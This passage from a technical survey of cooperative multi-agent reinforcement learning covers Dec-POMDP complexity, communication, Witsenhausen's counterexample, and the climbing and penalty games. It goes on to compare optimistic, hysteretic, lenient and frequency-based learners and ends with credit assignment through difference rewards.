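Goldsmith and Mundhenk also studied two competing teams of equal size. They asked whether the first team can choose policies that give all its members a positive expected reward, whatever policies the second team chooses. For teams of two or more, this problem is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any NP question in a single step. Once the first team has fixed its policies, the oracle checks whether the second team can defeat them.

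Replacing full observation with private observations raises the complexity of a team's planning problem from P to NEXP, and these classes are known to differ. Conflicting interests add an NP oracle, whose effect is less certain. If P equalled NP, the oracle would add nothing, so a proof that competition makes the problem strictly harder would also prove that P and NP differ. Measured by worst-case computing time, much of the difficulty is present before any interests conflict. This measure does not cover bargaining or deception.

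Goldsmith and Mundhenk left open the case of one player against another. In *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Allen later obtained the same complexity class for two competing teams of any size, under one definition of rational competition.

### What free communication changes

In the barrier problem, one message from Robot 1 raises the expected reward from 0 to 10. Pynadath and Tambe (2002) proved a general version of this result in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*. They assumed that sending messages doesn't reduce the reward, and that messages arrive immediately and without error and can contain an agent's entire observation.

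Under these conditions, a team can do no better than to share every observation at every step. Agents that share everything can match the result of any other arrangement, including one in which they stay silent, send only part of what they know or lie. They can work out what each agent would have said and done under that arrangement, then take the same actions.

All the agents now have the same information, so the planner can treat them as one agent that receives the joint observation and chooses the joint action. The Dec-POMDP becomes a POMDP, or an MDP if the combined observations reveal the state.

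| | Each agent sees the state | Combined observations reveal the state | Combined observations leave some of it hidden | No agent observes anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No messages, or costly ones** | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| **Free messages** | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

Each problem in the table is complete for the class shown. As the last column shows, an easier planning problem does not necessarily mean a better team. Removing every sensor reduces the complexity from NEXP to NP, but Pynadath and Tambe would expect it to reduce the reward too.

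The theorem also depends on the shared reward, because an agent with interests of its own might gain by reporting a false observation. A communication channel helps only if agents send the relevant facts and use what they receive, which teams of language-model agents often fail to do.

### When messages cost something

Messages usually take time, bandwidth or battery power, so a team has to decide when one is worth sending. Suppose the left side of the pillar is open nine times in ten and each message reduces the team's reward by 5. If the robots never communicate and always go left, they earn 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on average. If Robot 1 reports every time, they earn 10 − 5 = 5. The best plan is for Robot 1 to send a message only when the left side is blocked. The robots then earn 10 on every trip and lose 5 for a message on one trip in ten, for an average of 9.5.

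Under this plan, Robot 2 can infer from Robot 1's silence that the left side is open, but only because they agreed on this beforehand. The planner therefore has to choose the rule for sending messages together with the rules for acting on messages and silence. In the worst case, this is as hard as planning without a channel, because each message may reduce the reward so much that sending one is never worthwhile. Goldman and Zilberstein found that communication that reduces the reward did not lower worst-case complexity in any class they analysed.

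Deciding what to say is simpler if the agents' combined observations reveal the state and every message carries the same penalty, because agents then lose nothing by sending only their latest observation. This result doesn't hold when the penalties differ. For example, a robot might do better to send one coordinate of its position if sending both carries a larger penalty.

Pynadath and Tambe used their model to examine STEAM, a teamwork system that considers the downsides of a message before sending it. An earlier study had treated one STEAM-based team's suboptimal performance as an anomaly. Pynadath and Tambe recreated the task and traced the shortfall to STEAM's tendency to send unnecessary messages, which appeared across a significant range of tasks.

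### Team theory and Witsenhausen's counterexample

These models build on the team theory of Marschak and Radner, who studied organisations whose members share a goal but have different information. In the original theory, each member makes one decision, based on a fixed function of the state called its information structure. Pynadath and Tambe added noisy observations, a state that changes over time, and explicit messages.

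When agents act in sequence, an action can also serve as a message. Robot 1 might nudge the table towards the open side just before the pillar, so that Robot 2 can sense which way to go. If the nudge lowers the team's reward by 1, the team still gets 9 without any radio.

Witsenhausen showed in 1968 how much this possibility complicates even a very small problem. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, set it out as follows. Chance draws a starting number *x*₀ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Controller 1 sees *x*₀ exactly and shifts it by *u*₁, giving *x*₁ = *x*₀ + *u*₁. Controller 2 sees *x*₁ blurred by noise of standard deviation 1 and chooses *u*₂, its estimate of *x*₁. Both want to minimise the same expected cost:

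*J* = E[*k*²*u*₁² + (*x*₁ − *u*₂)²].

The first term penalizes controller 1's shift and the second penalizes controller 2's error. If controller 2 also knew *x*₀, both terms would be zero, because controller 1 could do nothing and controller 2 could set *u*₂ = *x*₀. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) proves the same for longer chains of controllers, provided each one also has access to what the earlier ones saw.

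For a single controller with costs and noise of this kind, the best rule is linear, meaning that it multiplies the observation by a constant. Witsenhausen's two controllers can do better with a nonlinear rule. With his values σ = 5 and *k* = 0.2, the best pair of linear rules costs about 0.96. If controller 1 instead moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5, its shifts cost about 0.40 on average. Controller 2 then only has to tell 5 from −5, which are ten standard deviations of the noise apart. It almost never errs, so the total cost is also about 0.40, less than half that of the best linear pair.

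In *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) confirmed numerically that linear rules are best for some values of σ and *k* and nonlinear rules for others. Lu and Li found that linear rules are optimal exactly when *k* is at or above a threshold, which is 0 for σ up to ½ and rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, so Witsenhausen's example lies far below it. They proved that no finite formula built from polynomials and exponentials describes an optimal rule for controller 1 there, even if it treats different ranges of *x*₀ separately. Simple rules may still come close to the optimum. Lu and Li cite work by Grover, Park and Sahai that approximates the optimal cost within a constant factor for all values of σ and *k*.

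### Easier cases and typical tasks

Goldman and Zilberstein looked for kinds of teamwork that avoid the worst case. In their main example, two robots must meet on a grid. Each knows its own position but cannot see the other, and its moves sometimes fail. Neither robot's actions affect where the other goes or what it observes, and their positions together make up the full state. Under these conditions, each robot needs to remember only its current position and the time, and planning is NP-complete instead of NEXP-complete.

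If there is also just one meeting place and every move has the same penalty, each robot can plan its own route there, and the problem is P-complete. It is still P-complete with several meeting places if neither robot would ever gain by changing its destination on the way. Without the independence conditions, the problem is NEXP-complete even with a goal state.

Those conditions are easy to break. An obstacle that both robots can push makes their movements depend on each other, and a flashlight carried by one can change what the other sees. The two robots lifting the table never satisfy the conditions, because whether the table rises depends on both of them.

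In *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, Allen and Zilberstein examined how different kinds of independence between agents affect the problem's complexity. If the agents are linked only through a joint reward, and their observations together reveal the state, the problem is NP-complete. If the reward splits into a separate part for each agent but their movements and observations affect one another, it remains NEXP-complete. If agents interact only through particular events, such as one finishing a job that another needs done first, the problem is NEXP-complete when the number of these links grows in proportion to the number of states, but falls to NP when it grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

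All these results describe the hardest tasks in a class. The tiling task is built so that one inconsistency among a million squares prevents a perfect score, and a warehouse job may contain nothing like it. A task in a low complexity class can also be hard in practice. Pynadath and Tambe point out that even the P-complete cases take time polynomial in the number of states, which may be impractically large. Amato adds that most real-world problems are intractable to solve optimally. The theorems do not establish how close a learning algorithm comes to the optimum on a particular task, so that has to be measured by experiment.

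## Experiments in small games: how learners with one reward miss the best outcome

Two small games have been standard tests of team learning since Claus and Boutilier published them in 1998. In each game, two agents simultaneously choose one of three actions, and both receive the reward listed for that pair of actions in a table that neither knows at the start. They repeat this, often thousands of times. Each game has only one state and neither agent has private observations, so the difficulty described in the previous section does not arise.

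### The climbing game

| | Agent 2: *a* | Agent 2: *b* | Agent 2: *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: *a*** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: *b*** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: *c*** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The team optimum is (*a*, *a*), worth 11. The joint action (*b*, *b*), worth 7, is also an equilibrium, but (*c*, *c*) is not, because Agent 1 can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to *b*.

Early in learning, both agents choose more or less at random. If Agent 2 picks each action a third of the time, Agent 1's actions have these average rewards:

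- *a*: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33
- *b*: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.67
- *c*: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.67

Agent 1 therefore turns to *c*, while *a*, the action required for the optimum, looks worst. Agent 2 has the same problem, with averages of −6.33 for *a*, −7.67 for *b* and 3.67 for *c*. These values are correct against a random partner, so more experience with such a partner would only confirm them. Agent 2 is also avoiding *a*, but it would have to choose *a* more than about 61% of the time, assuming it split its other choices evenly, for *a* to overtake *c* for Agent 1.

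The lifting game from the earlier sections is easier. Lifting is the better choice with a partner that acts at random, so early exploration pushes the robots towards the optimum.

Claus and Boutilier found that learners in the climbing game first settle on (*c*, *c*). While Agent 2 keeps choosing *c*, Agent 1 discovers that *b* gives a reward of 6. Agent 2 then finds that choosing *b* as well gives 7, and both agents stay with *b*. Each change increases their reward, but they end up with 7 instead of 11.

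They also argued that this ending is typical. In repeated games with a common reward, their learners almost surely reach some equilibrium, provided that the learning rate falls at a suitable pace, the agents keep trying every action, and the rate of exploration falls toward zero. The result does not guarantee that the equilibrium will be the best one. Reaching it may also take a long time, because each further step toward it depends on exploration that is becoming rarer.

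### The penalty game

| | Agent 2: *a* | Agent 2: *b* | Agent 2: *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: *a*** | 10 | 0 | *k* |
| **Agent 1: *b*** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: *c*** | *k* | 0 | 10 |

This game has two team optima, (*a*, *a*) and (*c*, *c*), and a poor but safe equilibrium at (*b*, *b*). If one agent aims for the first optimum and the other for the second, both receive *k*, which is zero or negative.

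Against a random partner, *a* and *c* each earn an average of (10 + *k*)/3 and *b* earns 2/3, so *b* looks best when *k* is below −8. At *k* = −100, *a* and *c* average −30. Claus and Boutilier varied *k* from 0 to −100 while keeping the reward for coordinating well at 10. In averages over 100 trials, the learners reached an optimum less often as the penalty grew.

### Why seeing the partner's actions helped little

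Joint-action learners, which observe what their partners do, are also prone to these traps. Claus and Boutilier found that *k* affected them and independent learners in the same general way in the penalty game. They also compared the two in a simpler game, with two actions and a reward of 10 for matching and 0 otherwise. Over 100 trials, both kinds of learner soon coordinated, about half the time on each of the two matching pairs. The joint-action learners were only somewhat faster.

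This happens because a joint-action learner weights the reward for each joint action by how often its partner has chosen its part of it. In the climbing game, the learner may have learned that (*a*, *a*) gives a reward of exactly 11. But if its partner has chosen its three actions equally often so far, the expected reward for *a* is again −6.33, about the same value that an independent learner reaches without seeing its partner's actions.

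A long record of the partner's behaviour can also make the agent slower to adapt. Suppose Agent 2 has seen Agent 1 choose *c* 100 times, and Agent 1 then switches to *b* for good. Agent 2 should switch to *b* too at once, since (*b*, *b*) gives a reward of 7 and (*b*, *c*) only 6. But because Agent 2 averages over the whole record, it won't prefer *b* until *b* makes up more than five-sixths of Agent 1's recorded choices, which takes over 500 further rounds. In their first trials, Claus and Boutilier found that a shorter memory helped considerably.

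They also tried other ways of choosing actions from the joint values in the penalty game with *k* = −10. One rule rated each action by the best joint value it could lead to, and it did badly because *a* and *c* both rate 10 and the agents had no way to settle on the same one. A second rule multiplied this best value by the estimated probability that the partner would make the matching choice, and the agents reached an optimum every time. Agents that mixed the best value with the ordinary average also reached an optimum every time, and they earned more reward while learning. These preliminary experiments suggest that the choice rule was limiting the joint-action learners.

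*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) tested the same idea in a task with many states. Two predators hunted two prey on a grid, and some predator teams learned a table of joint-action values. When each predator averaged over its partner's possible actions, these teams coordinated no more than independent learners. When both predators took the best joint action instead, they captured prey 42% faster in one setting on a 5×5 grid. On an 8×8 grid, this rule didn't help in any setting, because in most cases the team had never tried the best joint action. The prey were also learning, and one predator could make a capture alone, so the study is only indirect evidence about fully cooperative tasks.

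Implementation details can also change the result of such comparisons. On the larger grid, which method did best depended on how the program broke ties between equally valued actions, even though the agents had passed a check that they were learning.

### Five obstacles

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, identified five obstacles to coordination between independent learners.

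The penalty game has incompatible optima, like the two sides of the pillar. If the agents choose actions from different team optima, they receive *k*.

Non-stationarity is the shift in an action's value, familiar from the lifting game, as the partner learns.

Noisy rewards make this harder to detect. Kapetanakis and Kudenko devised a version of the climbing game in which (*b*, *b*) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always 7. An agent that receives 14 for *b* and then 0 cannot tell whether its partner chose a different action or the reward varied by chance.

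The partner's exploration is a separate problem from its learning, because an exploring partner has not changed its policy. If each of *n* agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them is exploring is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1, the chance that at least one agent explores on a given step is 19% for two agents, 41% for five and 65% for ten. One exploratory action can undo a good policy. Suppose two agents have settled on (*a*, *a*), and Agent 1 estimates the value of *a* at 11. If Agent 2 tries *b* once, the shared reward is −30. With a learning rate of 0.9, Agent 1's estimate becomes 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−30) = −25.9. Agent 1 abandons *a*, so *a* no longer earns Agent 2 the reward of 11 either. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate would fall only to 6.9, and Agent 1 would probably keep choosing *a*.

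The fifth obstacle is the shadowed equilibrium. A joint action shadows an equilibrium if the worst reward when one agent deviates from the equilibrium is lower than the worst reward when one agent deviates from that joint action. In the climbing game, the reward can fall to −30 if one agent deviates from (*a*, *a*) or (*b*, *b*), but never below 0 if one agent deviates from (*c*, *c*). So (*c*, *c*) shadows both (*b*, *b*) and the optimum, (*a*, *a*).

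Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, discuss a closely related effect, relative overgeneralization, in which learners drift towards actions that do tolerably well with many different partners. They note that this favours robustness over optimality, and that some problems call for robustness. But robustness is a weak reason to choose *c* in the climbing game. If Agent 2 aims for *a* but chooses at random with probability ε, *a* remains Agent 1's best choice until ε exceeds 58%. The agents avoid *a* because their partners choose almost at random early in training, when ε is close to 1.

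### Four ways to discount a bad reward

A low reward for *a* may be a poor measure of *a* itself, since the partner may have been exploring. Several learning rules are based on this idea, and they differ in how long a learner keeps attributing low rewards to its teammates' exploration.

The optimistic rule, which Lauer and Riedmiller published in 2000 as distributed Q-learning, never stops doing so. In a game with one state it works as follows:

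1. The agent starts every action's value at the lowest possible reward.
2. After each round, it raises the value of the action it took if the reward was higher than the stored value. Otherwise it leaves the value alone.
3. It changes its preferred action only when some other action has a strictly higher value.

This assumes that teammates will eventually choose their best actions and that every disappointing result is a temporary mistake on their part. In the climbing game, Agent 1's values become 11, 7 and 5, so *a* has the highest value. The third step handles incompatible optima. The first time the agents reach either optimum in the penalty game, both record a 10 in the same round and switch to the matching actions. When they later find the other 10, it only ties with the first, so neither agent switches again.

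Hysteretic Q-learning, from Matignon and colleagues, is more cautious. It uses the ordinary update with two learning rates, a larger one, α, when the new result is better than the estimate, and a smaller one, β, when it is worse. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, a reward of −30 lowers an estimate of 5 to 4.65, where plain Q-learning with α = 0.1 would lower it to 1.5. Worse results get less weight because they are assumed to come mostly from a teammate's exploration, but they still count because some may reflect the action's true value.

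With a random partner, a hysteretic estimate fluctuates around the value at which upward and downward corrections balance. For action *a* in the climbing game, solving 10(11 − *Q*) + (0 − *Q*) + (−30 − *Q*) = 0 gives *Q* ≈ 6.67. The table compares the resulting values for Agent 1.

| Update rule | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| Hysteretic, β = α/10 | 6.67 | 4.76 | 4.17 |
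| Optimistic | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Making the downward rate a tenth of the upward one is enough to reverse the ranking.

In lenient learning, agents become less tolerant of low rewards as they gain experience. Panait and colleagues give each action a temperature, which starts high and falls by 0.5% each time the agent chooses that action. A reward above the agent's current estimate for the action always updates the estimate. A lower reward updates it only with some probability, which starts at about 1% and rises as the temperature falls. With the settings in their experiments, an agent ignores nearly all low rewards for the first thousand or so uses of an action, and accepts about half of them after some 1,400. The reasoning is that teammates will give up most of their early choices, but the agent will have to work with their later ones.

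The frequency-based method comes from Kapetanakis and Kudenko, and Matignon and colleagues developed a variant called recursive FMQ. Each agent stores three numbers for every action: its average reward *Q*, the highest reward it has produced, *Q*max, and an estimate *F* of how often that highest reward occurs. It then ranks the actions by

*E* = (1 − *F*) *Q* + *F* *Q*max.

The more often an action's best reward recurs, the more weight the agent gives to that maximum, because frequent recurrence suggests that its teammates are cooperating reliably. If the best reward is rare, the agent relies more on the average. Suppose (*b*, *b*) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. For agents that keep choosing it, the average reward *Q* is 7, the frequency *F* of the best reward is 0.5, and the weighted estimate *E* is 10.5. Agents that keep choosing (*a*, *a*) receive 11 every time, so *E*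 is 11 and *a* ranks higher. Under the optimistic rule, agents would compare only the maximum rewards, 14 and 11, and choose *b*.

### How often the learners found the optimum

Matignon and colleagues ran each method for 500 trials per game and recorded how often the agents' preferred joint action at the end was optimal. They also included WoLF-PHC, a method designed for competitive games. An agent using it adjusts its policy slowly while it is doing better than usual and quickly while it is doing worse. The last column shows results for a version of the climbing game in which every cell is noisy. A dash marks an untested combination.

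| Method | Penalty, *k* = 0 | Penalty, *k* = −100 | Climbing | Climbing, one noisy cell | Climbing, all cells noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 100% | 97% | 16% | – | – |
| Optimistic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | – |
| WoLF-PHC | 100% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

In the climbing game, plain Q-learning found the best outcome in 16% of trials, while optimistic learning found it in every trial. Making the reward in a single cell noisy cut the optimistic learners' success to 7%, because they valued that cell at its high reward of 14 and ignored the times it paid 0.

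The balance calculation for hysteretic learning partly explains its results. With one noisy cell, Agent 1's value for *b* against a random partner rises to 6.13, just below the 6.67 for *a*. With noise everywhere, the values are 7.03 for *a*, 8.33 for *b* and 9.17 for *c*, so the ranking is as misleading as it was for plain Q-learning. Hysteretic learning gives less weight to worse-than-expected rewards, whether they result from a teammate's action or from chance, so it overrates the actions whose rewards vary most.

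The researchers tuned the settings by trial and error, so the table shows what each method can do at its best. The methods were not compared on equal terms. In the climbing game, plain Q-learners played 1,000 rounds per trial, while recursive FMQ learners played 5,000. Matignon and colleagues had also invented the two methods that did best with noise.

Matignon and colleagues left out lenient learning, partly because its settings were hard to tune and partly because they understood its results to be equivalent to those of FMQ. Panait and colleagues report that lenient learners did better than the original FMQ in the hardest version of the climbing game, where every cell is noisy. Over ten batches of 1,000 runs, their lenient learners found the optimum an average of 992 times per batch in the ordinary game, 999 times with one noisy cell, and 935 times with every cell noisy. The original FMQ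 succeeded in only about 40% of runs on that last game, despite extensive tuning. The 935 can't be compared directly with Matignon and colleagues' 58%, because the two papers print different rewards for some cells of the noisy game.

In that game, both lenient learners first overestimate *b* at about 14 and choose it repeatedly. Their leniency towards *b* runs out as they do so, and their estimate of it falls towards its true average. They have chosen *a* less often, so they are still lenient towards it, and its high rewards lead them to switch to it.

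### Exploration schedules

The 97% for plain Q-learning in the penalty game seems to contradict Claus and Boutilier, who expected a penalty of −100 to make the poor equilibrium virtually certain. The difference came from the exploration schedule. In these trials an agent chose each action with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *Q*/τ, where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Each schedule started with a high temperature and multiplied it by a fixed factor after each round. Matignon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of 3,000 rounds for each of seven schedules.

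| Starting temperature | Factor per round | Trials reaching an optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 61.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.995 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 0.997 | 96.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.998 | 73.4% |
| 500 | 0.995 | 85.3% |
| 100 | 0.995 | 84.8% |

With a factor of 0.9, the temperature drops below 1 after about 80 rounds, so the agents settle on actions while their estimates still reflect a partner choosing at random. Slower cooling helps because each agent can respond as its partner becomes more predictable. With a factor of 0.998, however, the temperature is still about 12 when the trial ends, which is high relative to rewards of 10, so the trial probably ended before these agents could settle.

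Changing the factor from 0.997 to 0.998 lowered performance by 23 percentage points, and nobody could have worked out the right value from the payoff table. The optimistic rule and recursive FMQ avoid this problem because they work with a constant exploration rate, and its exact level makes little difference.

### Teams of up to five agents

Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to larger teams. The agents earn 10 if at least half of them choose *a* and the rest *c*, but −100 if fewer than half choose *a* and the rest *c*. They earn 2 if at least half choose *b* and the rest *c*, and 0 otherwise. In the noisy version, the reward of 2 is replaced by either 12 or 6 with equal probability.

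| Method | 5 agents, no noise | 3 agents, noisy | 4 agents, noisy | 5 agents, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 100% | 98% | 6% | 10% |
| Optimistic | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WoLF-PHC | 100% | 87% | 0% | 1% |
| Hysteretic | 91% | 98% | 14% | 56% |
| Recursive FMQ | 97% | 99% | 92% | 94% |

Team size alone did little harm, since every method succeeded in at least 91% of trials with five agents and no noise. Most of them failed when noise was added. However, the noisy version also raises the second-best outcome's average reward from 2 to 9, which brings it much closer to the optimum and makes the two harder to tell apart. When the agents missed the optimum, they always coordinated on this second-best outcome and received 1 less per round on average.

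Five agents with three actions each have only 243 joint actions, yet these trials lasted 80,000 rounds. Matignon and colleagues warn that such long learning times could make the methods unsuitable for complex applications.

### From one state to many

Boutilier's 1999 game adds a few states to the same dilemma. One agent first chooses between a safe route with a reward of 7 and a state where the two agents must match their actions or receive a penalty *k*. At *k* = −100, plain Q-learners reached the best outcome in 6% of 200 trials, WoLF-PHC learners in 8%, and optimistic and hysteretic learners in all of them. When the safe route gave a reward of 14 or 0 at random, hysteretic learners reached it in 39% of trials and optimistic learners in none. The pattern from the climbing game therefore also holds when agents act over several steps.

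The results from small games held up less well in larger tasks. Matignon and colleagues had two predators chase a single, randomly moving prey on a 10×10 grid. The reward was 10 for a joint capture and −50 for a collision or an attack without support. WoLF-PHC, which never found the optimum in the climbing game, tied with hysteretic learning for the most captures, about 40 per 1,000 steps. Optimistic learners made about 25 and incurred the most penalties. Plain Q-learners had the fewest captures and the fewest penalties. These results are averages over only five runs, and nobody knows the best possible score.

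In one simulation, a surface with 270 small actuators, each a separate learner, had to push an object to a goal, which takes at least three steps. Despite their number, plain Q-learners got this down to about 20 steps after 300 trials. Only the actuators under or beside the object affect its movement, so at most 16 had to coordinate at any moment. The climbing game isolates one cause of failure, but a designer still has to find out whether a larger task contains that cause and how many agents it involves at once.

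### Deep learners and the same obstacle

Most current methods replace the table of values with a neural network, and researchers still use the climbing game to test them. *QSIM* (2026), for example, uses a rearranged version to see whether learners can escape a local optimum.

The hysteretic and lenient rules also have deep versions. However, deep Q-learners usually train on stored experience, much of it collected while their partners were following older policies, as Jiang, Su and Lu (2024) explain in *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. One remedy is to let the agents take turns learning while the others keep their policies fixed. In theory this leads to an equilibrium, though again not necessarily the best one. Another method, BQL, averages over chance events before it takes the maximum over partners' behaviour, whereas the optimistic rule confuses the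 two. BQL reaches the team optimum even in noisy environments if the learner can sample every way its surroundings might respond. The neural-network version only approximates this procedure, using a single store of experience.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the average reward with a formula that gives more weight to good outcomes:

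(1/λ) log E[*e*^(λ*Q*)].

This value approaches the ordinary average as λ approaches 0 and the maximum as λ grows, so a larger λ makes the learner more optimistic. In the climbing game with λ = 0.2, Agent 1's actions are worth 6.03, 4.50 and 2.26 against a random partner, so *a* ranks first.

They tested the idea on a small grid where the best position carries a penalty of 10 if the partner strays. Agents that used the ordinary average settled on a safer but worse equilibrium, while the optimistic agents mostly reached the best position. The researchers computed every value exactly, so estimation error cannot be why the first group fell short. That group's result agrees with a theoretical result in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, that noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly the one that is safer when a partner's choice is uncertain, over the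 one with the highest payoff.

In a second task, where two agents balance a ball on a shared table, the choice of method hardly mattered. Over ten runs, average returns were 169.2 for the best optimistic setting, 167.9 for hysteretic learning and 167.1 for plain Q-learning. These gaps are smaller than the standard deviation across plain Q-learning's runs, which was 4.1.

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent test with neural networks. Eight predators hunted prey that at least two of them had to capture together, and the team received a penalty when one attacked alone. With no penalty, every method did well. As the researchers raised the penalty to 5, agents trained with existing methods stopped attacking and their return fell to about 0. This is the climbing game's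 failure on a larger scale, since agents avoid an action that is penalized when no partner joins in.

Tao and colleagues also generated random games in which the agents earn a positive reward only if they all agree, and a large negative reward if even one agent deviates. With three agents and five actions, the simplest existing methods found the smallest positive reward, and better methods found a moderate one. With five agents, existing methods rarely found any positive reward.

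Their own method did better on both tests. It lets the agents settle on a joint action, subtracts that action's value from the values of all the others, sets any negative result to zero, and trains again. Suppose the best joint action gives a reward of 8, the agents have settled on one that gives 5, and mismatches give −12. After the subtraction, the best action is worth 3 and everything else 0, so the penalties no longer make the best action look bad. The method needs centralised training because it uses a separate network to estimate the value of joint actions. Even so, it often missed the optimum with five agents and eight actions, where only 8 of 32,768 joint actions give any reward.

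The simpler methods were already competitive on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles that researchers widely use to compare team-learning methods. Tao and colleagues attribute this to how little one unit's action in a single step affects the outcome of a battle. A team can therefore score well there without ever facing a choice like the one between *a* and *c*.

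## Credit assignment: from one team reward to a signal for each agent

When many agents affect a single reward, each one's action hardly changes it, so the reward carries little information about what any one of them did.

### Why a common reward teaches slowly

Suppose *n* warehouse robots share a reward *G* equal to the number of orders they complete in an hour, so that *G* = *X*₁ + … + *X*ₙ. Suppose also that the robots' contributions are independent and vary equally, each with standard deviation σ. The covariance between *G* and one robot's contribution *X*ᵢ is then σ², and the standard deviation of *G* is σ√*n*. The correlation between them is therefore

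σ² / (σ × σ√*n*) = 1/√*n*.

If a team reward is the sum of the robots' contributions, and those contributions are independent with equal variance, the correlation between one robot's contribution and the reward is 0.5 for 4 robots and 0.1 for 100. In the larger team, a robot's own work accounts for 1% of the variance in the reward it learns from.

Sharing a reward can make learning much slower. Suppose σ is 1 and one robot tries a new route that brings in half an order more per hour, while the others carry on as before. If the robot goes by its own count, it needs about 32 hours on each route before the expected difference equals two standard errors. If it goes by the total for 100 robots, it needs about 3,200. The shared reward is right on average, so more experience helps, but the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of robots.

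Policy-gradient methods have the same problem. They adjust a policy directly, making an action more likely if the return that followed was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. The gap between the actual and the expected return is the advantage. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, split the variance of one agent's update into a part from its own exploration and a part from everyone else's:

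variance ≈ σ²(own) + (*n* − 1) σ²(others).

In a game where each agent places one unit of demand on one of *n* resources and all agents share the congestion penalty, the measured variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500.

Yang and Liu also simulated a data centre whose dispatchers assign jobs to servers. With two dispatchers, two standard methods that learn from the shared reward did about as well as theirs. With ten, theirs did better, scoring −9.7 against about −29 for the standard methods. Their method uses a queueing model to work out what an efficient workload looks like, then gives each agent a signal for whether its action moved the system towards that workload. This is only possible where engineers already have such a model.

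Growth can also be faster than proportional to the size of the team. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) analyses agents that update one after another and reweight old data to account for the updates already made. Because the agents share one advantage estimate, they may all shift towards the same action. If each of ten agents makes its action 1.5 times as likely, the joint action becomes about 58 times as likely, and a few old samples dominate the calculation.

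### The lazy agent

Noise can also combine with unequal skill to stop one agent from learning at all. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) called this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, after finding it in two agents trained as a single central learner. Once one agent had learned something useful, the other's exploration got in its way and lowered the team's reward, so the second agent learned to do little.

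Their example is a two-player soccer team whose reward is the number of goals. Suppose the better player scores with 30% of its shots, the weaker one scores with 10%, and each attack ends in one shot. A shot by the weaker player instead of its partner lowers the expected score by 0.2 goals, so the weaker player learns to leave the shooting to its partner. That is the right choice at their current skill levels, but the weaker player stops practising, and the team never finds out whether it could have had two good scorers.

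The lazy agent gains nothing by being lazy, because its whole payoff is the team's reward and it would benefit as much as its partner from a second scorer. When the reward is purely shared, the fault lies in the learning signal. Some work on language models, including *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), calls similar behaviour free-riding, but the word fits poorly unless the agent also has a private cost to avoid, like an employee who saves effort by shirking while colleagues earn the bonus.

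### Difference rewards

One remedy is to give each agent the difference that its action made. Wolpert and Tumer developed this idea around 2001. The difference reward compares what happened with what would have happened if agent *i* had taken a default action *c*ᵢ, such as standing still, while the others did the same as before:

*D*ᵢ(**a**) = *G*(**a**) − *G*(*c*ᵢ, **a**₋ᵢ).

To see how this affects agent *i*'s choices, take two of its actions, *x* and *y*, and hold the others' actions fixed. The second term does not depend on what agent *i* does, so it cancels:

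*D*ᵢ(*x*, **a**₋ᵢ) − *D*ᵢ(*y*, **a**₋ᵢ) = *G*(*x*, **a**₋ᵢ) − *G*(*y*, **a**₋ᵢ).

The difference reward therefore ranks agent *i*'s actions as the team reward does. It removes noise because everything the agent could not affect appears in both terms and cancels. In the warehouse, this removes the other 99 robots' orders, and the correlation between a robot's reward and its own contribution rises from 0.1 to 1. Yang and Liu argue that noise from team-mates still grows with team size under credit methods of this kind. Their objection is fair when an algorithm has to estimate the difference from the shared return, but an exact difference has no such noise if the team reward is the sum of the agents' contributions.

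The ranking stays the same, so the traps remain. In the climbing game, if the default is *c* and Agent 2 chooses at random, Agent 1's average difference rewards are −8 for *a*, −7.33 for *b* and 0 for *c*. Each is 1.67 lower than the average team reward for that action, so *c* still looks best.

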